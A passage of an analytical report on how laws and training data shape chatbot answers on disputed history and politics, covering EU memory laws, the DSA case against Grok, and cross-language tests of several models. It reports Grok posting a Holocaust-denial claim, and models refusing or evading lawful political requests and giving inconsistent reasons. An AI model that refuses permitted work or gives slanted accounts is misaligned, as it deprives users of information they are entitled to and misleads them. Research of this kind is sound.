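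The designation may not cover every answer, because it rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people don't experience ChatGPT as a search engine, because the chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web. They compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess too. ChatGPT can answer a question about history, such as what happened at Jedwabne, from its training alone, and it is unsettled whether the designation covers such answers.

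Even the narrower reading would help outsiders study slant, because vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to investigate systemic risks. These could include how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources on a disputed massacre.

The same rules cover Grok indirectly, because xAI built it into X, a designated platform. X is therefore responsible for the risks that Grok creates there. But X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it has published, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that platforms shouldn't be free to leave such products out. She is surely right, since a company that can choose which products to assess will be tempted to omit the worst one. Whoever runs a chatbot that is neither a very large service nor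 part of one has none of these duties, but is still subject to national criminal law.

### Which denials are crimes?

Many European countries have memory laws, which penalise or require particular statements about historical events. In 2008 the EU's governments agreed on a common minimum, Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA, which requires every member state to punish people who publicly condone, deny or grossly trivialise genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The requirement applies only when the crimes targeted a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, and the speaker acts intentionally and in a way likely to incite violence or hatred against that group.

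Governments kept a good deal of discretion. They may choose to punish only statements that are likely to disturb public order, or that are threatening, abusive or insulting. They may also limit the offences of denial and gross trivialisation to crimes that a court has already established. The Holocaust meets that condition because of the Nuremberg trials, but the mass killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire from 1915 does not, at least if the ruling must come from an international court.

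France had a stricter law than the EU minimum long before that minimum existed. Under the Gayssot Act of 1990, contesting the crimes against humanity tried by the Nuremberg tribunal carries up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the statement was likely to incite hatred. France recognised the Armenian genocide by law in 2001, but when parliament tried to make it a crime to deny genocides that French law recognises, the Constitutional Council struck the measure down in 2012 as a violation of free speech. Since 2017 the denial offence has covered other genocides if a French or international court has convicted someone for them. It therefore covers the genocide in Rwanda but not the Armenian genocide.

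In Germany, anyone who publicly approves of, denies or plays down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace faces up to five years in prison. In 2022 Germany extended the ban to other genocides and war crimes, with a maximum of three years, but only if the statement is also likely to incite hatred or violence. German law exempts statements that serve research, teaching or reporting on history, so a chatbot can explain what Holocaust deniers claim and why they are wrong.

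A chatbot might produce illegal content in France or Germany if it gave equal space to arguments that the gas chambers existed and arguments that they didn't, as though both were credible. Refusing to answer would be lawful, because these countries' laws forbid Holocaust denial but don't require anyone to affirm that the Holocaust happened.

Poland has long punished the denial of communist crimes as well as Nazi ones. Someone who denied that Soviet police shot thousands of Polish officers at Katyn in 1940 could be prosecuted in Poland, but not under France's denial offence. In early 2018 the Polish parliament also made it a crime to claim publicly, "contrary to the facts", that the Polish nation or state shared responsibility for Nazi crimes. The offence carried up to three years in prison and covered statements made abroad. The law exempted art and scholarship but not journalism.

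The Polish government had good reason to object to the phrase "Polish death camps", which foreign newspapers and politicians had used repeatedly. Germany built and ran the camps and killed millions of Polish citizens, about half of them Jews. A chatbot that uses the phrase without explaining it misinforms its users. Critics replied that the new offence would also frighten people out of discussing Jedwabne. The words "contrary to the facts" should have protected them, but a journalist would have had to rely on a prosecutor's view of the facts.

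Israel and the United States protested, and on 27 June 2018 Poland's parliament repealed the criminal provisions, less than four months after they took effect. It kept the civil provisions, so the state historical institute and private associations can still sue over damage to the country's good name. Under that law, a developer whose chatbot blamed "the Poles" for the Holocaust could have to publish an apology but could not be imprisoned.

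The French and German offences mainly protect groups of people from hatred, while the Polish law of 2018 protects the reputation of a nation, much like China's rule against harming the national image. The Polish law is harder to defend because a true statement can damage a reputation. Some historians oppose both kinds of law. In 2005 Pierre Nora and 18 other French intellectuals, most of them historians, signed *Liberté pour l'histoire*, a petition to repeal France's memory laws, including the relevant parts of the Gayssot Act. They argued that neither parliaments nor courts should define historical truth. The best answer to them is that Holocaust denial is almost never an attempt to study history. But that argument has to be made separately for each event, as a case about Armenia showed.

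### Why Strasbourg treated the Armenian genocide differently

All EU member states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the European Court of Human Rights can limit their memory laws. Its leading case on such laws came from Switzerland, which is a party to the Convention but not an EU member.

In 2005 Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, told audiences at three events in Switzerland that the Armenian genocide was an "international lie". He rejected the word "genocide" but didn't deny that there had been massacres and deportations. Swiss courts convicted him under a law against racial discrimination and fined him. In *Perinçek v Switzerland* (2015), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by ten votes to seven that the conviction violated his freedom of expression.

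The majority found that Perinçek was speaking on a matter of public interest and had not called for hatred or intolerance. He had blamed the great powers, not Armenians, for the "lie". His speeches hadn't caused serious tension in Switzerland, which had no close historical link to events in the Ottoman Empire 90 years earlier. International law didn't oblige Switzerland to punish him either. The judges declined to rule on whether the killings amounted to genocide.

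The Court has long allowed states to punish Holocaust denial, so it had to explain why it treated denial of the Armenian genocide differently. The majority reasoned that in countries that experienced Nazism, Holocaust denial always implies antisemitism and hostility to democracy, even when the speaker presents it as research. Judges can therefore presume that it incites hatred, whereas a state that punishes denial of the Armenian genocide has to show that the speech does so. The majority put little weight on the Holocaust being better proven.

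The seven dissenting judges objected to this reliance on geography. If denying a genocide attacks the dignity of the victims' descendants, they argued, it does so in Lausanne as much as in Istanbul, and human rights shouldn't weaken with distance. Their argument is strong, particularly because so many descendants of Armenian survivors live in western Europe. The majority's best reply is that the case concerned a criminal conviction for an opinion. A state can support the descendants by milder means, as France did when it recognised the genocide by law.

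Distance is an even weaker guide for chatbots. Perinçek spoke to audiences in particular halls, and judges could ask how tense the country was at the time. A developer serves the same model to users in Yerevan, Berlin and Zurich at the same time, and often knows little about them beyond their approximate location.

The judgment does make some answers safer than others. A chatbot can say that most genocide scholars call the killings of 1915 a genocide and that Turkey rejects the term. That answer is accurate, gives each view due weight and is very unlikely to break the law anywhere in the EU. The same wording would be wrong for the Holocaust, because "most historians" would suggest a dispute that doesn't exist. In Turkey, which also belongs to the Convention, the legal risk comes from calling the killings a genocide rather than from denying it, and prosecutors have used a law against insulting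 the Turkish nation to pursue writers who discussed them.

### Grok and the gas chambers

In November 2025 Grok replied to a French-language post on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, not for mass killing. This is a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The Auschwitz Memorial objected, and Grok later acknowledged the error. Prosecutors in Paris, who were already investigating X over its algorithms, added the denial to their case.

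The investigation has since grown. On 3 February 2026 French police and Europol searched X's Paris office in a case covering Grok's Holocaust denial and its sexualised images of women and children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns X, ignored a summons for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported on 7 May that investigating judges had taken over the case. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. In France this step makes someone an official suspect, but it is not a charge at trial or a finding of guilt.

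Musk was apparently still not a formal suspect in late August. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported that Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section in Paris, was calling for the judges to make him one, in a book due out on 2 September. No court has yet ruled on whether Grok's answer was a crime.

As with India's law on religious insults, a conviction for the denial itself would require proof that a person or company was at fault. The model's answer alone would not be enough. The defence can argue that nobody at xAI wrote or wanted the sentence, and that Grok corrected itself. The prosecution has a better case than if a chatbot had made the claim in a private conversation, because Grok posted it publicly on a platform that belongs to the same group. Its case would be stronger if it could show that staff knew about the post and left it up, or that someone loosened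 the model's safeguards knowing that such posts were likely to follow.

The Commission's proceedings have a different focus from those in Paris. In September 2025 it asked X for information about Grok, including antisemitic posts from the middle of that year, according to IT-Online. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, but the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives sexually explicit images as its example of illegal content and doesn't mention Holocaust denial. The Commission could still consider Holocaust denial, because it is illegal in several member states and the investigation covers the spread of illegal content in general. The legal question is also easier than the one in Paris, because the Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone intended a particular post. Articles 34 and 35 of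 the DSA, which Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, identifies as the basis of the case, required X to assess and reduce the risks from Grok.

Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, treated the investigation as still open. She asks what regulators can be expected to do about contested content if they can't act effectively against images of child abuse, whose illegality is hardly in doubt. The delay may partly reflect American pressure. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in an earlier DSA case that wasn't about Grok, and X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in the case, and accused the Commission of trying to control American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission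 spokesperson replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens.

The objection about jurisdiction is weak for a platform with at least 45 million users in the EU. The American government's argument about speech is stronger. US law protects even Holocaust denial, and an American developer may reasonably worry that a fine based on French or German law will change what its model tells users in Ohio. But the Commission has to defend its decisions before independent judges, and X can challenge them without first showing that it holds a citizen's right to free speech, a requirement the Karnataka High Court imposed in India.

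### China, India and the EU compared

The EU column combines two levels of law, because Brussels supervises the companies while national parliaments decide which statements about history are crimes.

| | China | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the wrong answer? | The central government, through a list of 31 risks; developers write the first set of test questions | Parliament, ministries and courts, which often disagree; the Survey of India for maps | National parliaments and courts for history; EU law for manipulation |
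| Does control come before or after release? | Before, through filing and tests, and again after every important update | Mostly after, through takedown orders and prosecutions | Mostly after for unlawful statements; the largest models and services must also assess risks in advance |
| Must a model affirm something, or only avoid it? | Both: it must answer most questions about history and the political system, within the official limits | Mostly avoid; a map must show the official border | Only avoid: denial can be a crime, but silence is not |
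| Who can challenge the rule? | Users have no procedure for contesting a slanted account; they can complain about harm to their own rights | Indian citizens and groups, in the High Courts; a 2025 ruling denies foreign companies the right to free speech | Companies, in the EU courts; convicted people, in national courts and then in Strasbourg |
| What is the penalty? | Loss of registration; up to three years in prison for seriously insulting heroes and martyrs | Up to three years in prison for malicious religious insult or promoting enmity; six months for a wrong map; loss of safe harbour | Up to 7% of turnover for manipulation and 6% under the DSA; up to five years in prison for Holocaust denial in Germany |

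## How do answers change with the language and the model's maker?

Laws in China, India and the EU set requirements for developers, but researchers have to test chatbots to find out what they write. They put the same question to one model in several languages, or to models from several countries, and compare the answers. These tests have mostly covered borders and Chinese politics. Both the language and the maker change the answers, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers score them.

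### One border in several languages

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch built the best-known test of this kind, a dataset called BorderLines, for *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023). They took 251 disputed territories from a list on English Wikipedia and wrote a multiple-choice question for each, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. They then used software to translate each question into the claimants' main languages. Including the English versions, the dataset has 726 questions in 49 languages.

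The consistency score is the percentage of answer pairs that agree. Suppose a model says that Jammu and Kashmir belongs to India when asked in Hindi or English, but to Pakistan when asked in Urdu. Only the Hindi and English answers match, so one of the three pairs agrees and the score is about 33. Three matching answers would score 100, whichever country they named.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 70.8 across all the territories, compared with 43.5 for random guessing. It scored 65.6 on the territories for which Wikipedia's list named no single controlling country. Where the list did name one, GPT-4 gave that country as its answer 76.9% of the time in the country's own language and 63.2% of the time in its rivals' languages, or about 22% more often in its own. Telling the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper cut this relative gap to about 10%, while telling it to answer as a citizen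 of the claimant country raised the gap to about 34%. A business customer could produce either effect with one line in a system prompt.

These scores are out of date, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times. The test was also harsh, because it told the model to pick one country, which left no room to explain who claims what. GPT-4 added some of that context anyway. In Russian, it said Crimea belonged to Russia but noted that other countries recognise it as Ukrainian, and in Ukrainian, it said Crimea belonged to Ukraine and called the annexation illegal.

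Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) reused the questions in a follow-up on web search, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They collected 118 million articles from state media, a category that ranges from Russia's RT to the BBC, and let four models from 2024 consult them before answering. In one setup, a model received only articles from the outlets of the country whose language the question used. This shifted its answers towards that country's claims, most strongly with English articles, which governments mostly publish for foreigners. For two of the models, the language gap then exceeded 100%, meaning they named the controlling country more than twice as often in its own language as in its rivals' languages.

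When the models were given text from all the claimants' outlets together, their answers varied less between languages but agreed less with Wikipedia. The researchers call this a loss of factuality, which is too strong, because the answers counted as correct came from Wikipedia, and this favors a model that uses Wikipedia over one that uses any other source. The results also provide little evidence about India, whose state media is mostly radio and television and barely appears in the collection.

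### Who invented the radio?

An answer about an invention can name several people, while an answer about a border may have to name just one country. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages and collected 75,896 answers. The models were fairly recent, including versions of GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.

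Russia celebrates Alexander Popov as the inventor of the radio, while Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi. Popov appeared in 85% of the models' answers to questions in Russian, but in only about half of their answers in other languages. Asking in Chinese raised the share of answers that mentioned Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, by 19 percentage points. Marconi, Bell and Newton appeared in 98% to 100% of answers in every language.

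Only 4.6% of the answers presented a single inventor as settled fact, so the models usually acknowledged the dispute. The slant came from omissions, which varied by language. Someone who asks about the radio in Russian will almost certainly read about both men, while someone who asks in English may get an answer that doesn't mention Popov.

Language also affects answers about more sensitive history. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) compares the most common answer in each language with the consensus across all models and languages. Answers about the Holocaust in Romania were nearly the same in every language. But answers in Hungarian had an agreement score of only 0.38 on a statement about demography, apparently in Transylvania, which Romania gained from Hungary after the First World War.

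### Chinese and American models on Chinese politics

Answers also vary with the model's maker. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared how models from different regions described prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in the descriptions differed between regions, and between languages within the same model. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models differed according to whether they were aimed at users abroad or at home. The paper's title slightly overstates what such a comparison can show, because a model can pick up a view from its training text without anyone at the company holding it.

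The maker seems to matter most when its own country is involved. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covers four disputes among Korea, China and Japan. In its tests, language mainly changed the answers to plain factual questions. The model's home country had more influence on answers about the disputes, especially when that country was involved.

The most detailed study of Chinese models is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, generally 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

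Pan and Xu also found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the essential facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan's rate was only about 8%, perhaps because it refused most of the hard questions and so had fewer chances to get them wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

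Chinese law is the obvious explanation for why Chinese models refuse more often, but their training text, customers or budgets might also explain it. When Pan and Xu asked the questions again in English, every model refused less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two groups were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions. Weak engineering or unusual training text should have caused problems on those questions too. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. But it came out of a university, which may explain its openness equally well, and Pan and Xu say they haven't proved what caused the refusals.

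Counting refusals probably understates the restrictions, because it misses evasive replies. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that 23% of Chinese models' answers to political questions in Chinese were evasive, compared with 2% in English. In Pan and Xu's test, for example, one Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship by stating that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English either refused or steered the reader when asked the same questions in Chinese.

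In 2025, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates were low, though. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese.

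NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found a wider gap between languages. The Chinese model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. But NIST had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

NIST is not a disinterested judge. Its announcement about DeepSeek quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". NIST also tests only for Chinese narratives, so its results can't show whether American models repeat American ones. It doesn't always run these tests, even on Chinese models. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model's capabilities, security and safeguards, but not political narratives.

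American models' answers also change with the language. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a test of ten prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty, found that several Western models also did worse in Chinese. China's registration rules don't apply to models not offered there, so the likelier cause is the Chinese text the models learned from.

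### Eight chatbots on wider questions

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, at a think tank called The Future of Free Speech, measured how willing models are to discuss controversial subjects at all, whereas most of the tests above are meant to detect one country's influence. In August and September 2025, they gave eight models the same 64 lawful prompts in English, on subjects that included Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and transgender athletes. They requested the arguments behind a position in 24 prompts and a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. The table shows how many prompts each model accepted.

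| Model | Home country | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | US | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | US | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | France | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | US | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | US | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 75% | 40% | 53% |

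GPT-5 and DeepSeek have the same total, but they refused different things. GPT-5 explained every position and refused only to write some of the posts, so a user could still learn what each side thinks. DeepSeek refused about a fifth of both kinds of prompt, and every argument it refused to give concerned a subject that is sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs. Ranking models by total would hide the difference between a general reluctance to write propaganda and a refusal to discuss subjects sensitive to one government.

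Comparing a model's responses to different political claims can help distinguish special treatment of China from general caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether each model helps less often with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China than with other political claims. For ten of the nineteen models, the drop was under 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 helped more often with the claims about China (83%) than with harmless ones (70%), which suggests general caution about politics.

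A model that is willing to answer may also answer inaccurately. Grok 4 accepted all 64 prompts about two months before Grok posted its Holocaust denial on X. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues submitted each prompt only once per model, so a difference of a few points in their table could be due to chance.

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on 30 national subjects across 15 countries, including West Papua in Indonesia and the military dictatorship in Argentina. Local specialists wrote a short reference text on each subject. Other experts then scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

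The chatbots mostly sounded neutral, with average neutrality scores ranging from 3.75 in Argentina and Indonesia to 4.69 in the United Kingdom. Scores for balance, which measures whether an answer includes the relevant sides, were lower, at 3.38 for Peru and 3.50 for both France and India. For example, answers on French secularism described the principle and mentioned "tensions" but often left out the laws of 2004 and 2010 that restricted headscarves in schools and face coverings in public. Readers can miss an omission like that because the wording doesn't sound partisan.

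The two Indian subjects were caste and "bulldozer justice", the practice of demolishing the homes of people accused of crimes, many of them Muslims. The chatbots called the demolitions contested but varied in how clearly they named the politicians and communities involved. None of these studies deals closely with India's religious disputes, though this one comes nearest. BorderLines covers only claims between countries, so it leaves out Ayodhya. The 15-country study used Hindi as well as English but published combined scores, so readers can't tell whether Hindi speakers got a different account.

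Little is known about how chatbots describe the Babri Masjid to Hindi and Urdu speakers. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions in Hindi, Urdu and English, scoring each answer separately on the recorded events, the court's ruling and matters of belief, and noting what it leaves out.

### What a difference proves

A model that gives Crimea to Russia in Russian and to Ukraine in Ukrainian is inconsistent, but comparing the two answers doesn't show which, if either, is neutral. Consistency doesn't show that a model is fair either. Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 on the Taiwan test in both Chinese and English, and a developer could score 100 on BorderLines by using one government's map everywhere.

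Some differences also have causes other than bias. Machine translation can garble a place name, and a model may have less information in a language with little training text. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some apparent refusals were answers stating that the model had no information about the politician in question. As a check against false positives, Guey and colleagues included the question of who invented magnetic resonance imaging. The rival inventors are all associated with English, so any effect of language on that question would have been noise.

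To measure more than inconsistency, researchers need a reference answer, and choosing one means taking a position. BorderLines asks whose territory a place is but scores the answer by which country controls it, so a model that names the country with the better legal claim can lose points. The Romanian study uses the consensus of the models, so a correct answer looks like an outlier if most of the models learned the same mistake. The sentence "China administers Aksai Chin, which India claims" is accurate and would do well by BorderLines' standard. But an Indian official with a list of Chinese narratives, or a Chinese official with a list of Indian ones, might flag it for treating the territory as open to dispute.

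The results also depend on the grader. Guey and colleagues had two AI models grade the same answers. The graders agreed 98.4% of the time on which inventors an answer named, but only 79.1% of the time on whether it presented the credit as settled, partly disputed or fully open. The finding about Popov is therefore solid, but the finding that 60.5% of answers treated the credit as fully open could change with another grader. Pan and Xu's method for detecting inaccurate answers matched human judgement 83% of the time, which is good enough to show a gap between 22% and 8% but not one between 8% and 10%.

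Dragomir and colleagues used human experts as graders, but accept that a different panel might have scored neutrality or balance differently, particularly on subjects such as caste and secularism. One remedy is to let the parties to a dispute grade the answers, as Stray and colleagues did in their American study, and to report each side's scores separately.

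## How do one country's speech controls reach users elsewhere?

One country's speech controls can affect the answers that models give to users elsewhere, an effect called spillover. For example, American models give friendlier answers about Beijing in Chinese. Some spillover comes from training text that a government wrote or arranged. Spillover may also explain why models decline to help people criticise certain foreign governments, even when those people live where the criticism is legal. The evidence that training text causes spillover is much stronger than the evidence about what causes the refusals.

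### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues used six linked studies to trace how state-controlled media influences models through their training text. They started with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, by comparing sequences of five words.

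About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched the state articles. The share was higher among documents on politics, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on which leader or institution they mentioned. When the researchers searched for wording copied from the state articles and from Chinese Wikipedia, the state articles matched 12 times as many documents. The paper also reports a ratio of 41 to one, but that figure counts Wikipedia pages by web address instead of by copied wording.

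Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other websites had copied the wording or used the same stock phrases, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They gave five models the first half of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. A model is unlikely to do that unless the phrases were in its training text.

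The researchers tested what such text does to a model using Llama 2, an older Meta model that had learned from very little Chinese. They trained copies of it further on scripted articles, other state-controlled news about the same topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers about Chinese politics with the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. After 64,000 scripted articles, the copy answered "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China a democracy, whereas the original model had called it autocratic.

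The effect carried over to questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share characters with the mainland's simplified Chinese, and to a lesser extent to questions in Korean. People in Taiwan and Hong Kong write in traditional characters, so mainland newspapers may influence the answers they get.

This experiment shows that the text can shift a model, but not how far it has shifted commercial ones. Models tend to be influenced most by the last text they were given, which here was the scripted articles.

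The researchers therefore also tested commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, all translated into one language so that they couldn't tell which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, which is close to chance. With an AI judge, the figure for questions about China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In an example from PBS, the American broadcaster, ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

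Those tests date from 2023 and 2024. The team has since repeated three of the six studies on newer models, and all of them still gave friendlier answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese.

### Thirty-seven countries

If state media causes the language gap, the gap should also appear in other countries whose governments control the press. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, including India and Pakistan but not China. They chose countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers, because each country's media should supply much of the text in that language. They asked four GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in both the national language and English. They then compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

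Answers in the national language favoured the government more in countries where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models' answers were, if anything, less favourable in the national language.

People may write more kindly about their own country in their own language, but that can't easily explain why the gap varies with press freedom, because it should happen in Denmark as much as in Turkmenistan. The result is still a correlation, and it doesn't distinguish the effects of propaganda from those of censorship. If journalists leave out criticism because they fear prison, a model will learn a flattering picture of the country even if its training data includes nothing written by officials.

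The choice of countries also excludes English, Spanish and Arabic, which many countries share. The effect is probably strongest in languages with little text online. In the 136-country collection, Li and colleagues found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. When a Uyghur speaker in Germany asks a chatbot about Xinjiang, Chinese state media may therefore influence the answer, even though the user is far from Chinese regulators.

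### Ten models and a protest flyer

The Oversight Board asked every question in English for its July 2026 study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, so language can't explain the results. The Board makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in the study, which included a Meta model.

In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It wrote seven requests about each target and sent each request to every model five times, for a total of 14,000 attempts. After technical failures, 13,524 responses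 remained.

The requests came from an Australian internet address and went to servers mainly in the United States. The Board used the models directly, not through the companies' apps, and turned off the cloud providers' extra filters, so any refusal came from the model itself.

Two of the seven requests asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical poem. On average, the models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive states and 14% about the permissive ones, but the rates differed greatly between models.

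| Model | Refusals, permissive states | Refusals, restrictive states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Given the overall averages of 14% and 34%, the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must together have refused about 45% of the requests about permissive states and about 66% of those about restrictive ones. Three American models in the table had a wider gap than either Chinese model, so the home country's laws can't be the whole explanation.

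Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused to write one about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, it cited a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country", which it did not apply to Trump or Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer about the Thai king, saying it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting a monarch but don't bind someone in Australia. The Board warns that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of the real cause, and it wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer.

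Most of these models are now out of date. When the Board tested Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had already released its successor. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 have since come out, and Meta has a new proprietary system, Muse Spark. The percentages in the table therefore apply to the versions tested, not to the companies' current products.

The gap remains, though. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* describes a test of GPT-4o and three newer American models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The researchers changed only the city names and the word for the government. The American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China, none of those set in a foreign democracy and 0.3% of those set in invented cities. The four Chinese models refused 86.1%, 24.0% and 28.5%, respectively.

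### Results that don't fit

Restrictive laws explain the Board's results less well than the averages suggest. Taiwan protects political criticism, but its refusal rate was the fifth highest of the ten places, above that of one restrictive state. The two Claude models refused most often on Taiwan. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for flyers about President Lai Ching-te, as many as it refused about Erdoğan. Perhaps these models treat anything close to a dispute with Beijing as sensitive.

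Turkey is an exception in the other direction. The Board chose it because the country actively enforces laws against criticising the authorities, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested about Erdoğan.

The gap also disappeared when the Board asked for opinions. In three requests, it demanded a yes or no on whether a leader or institution was doing a good job, deserved support or gave people good reason to protest. The models refused 41% of these for both restrictive and permissive states. They also refused nearly all requests for material that justified or depicted violence, 92% for restrictive states and 94% for permissive ones.

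When models gave an opinion, they were more likely to answer that users should support permissive governments than restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick cited human rights in nearly every answer that a restrictive government didn't deserve support. But models were also more likely to answer that there was no good reason to protest when the government was restrictive. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers (133 of 232), compared with 12% (18 of 145) for permissive governments.

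### The August headlines

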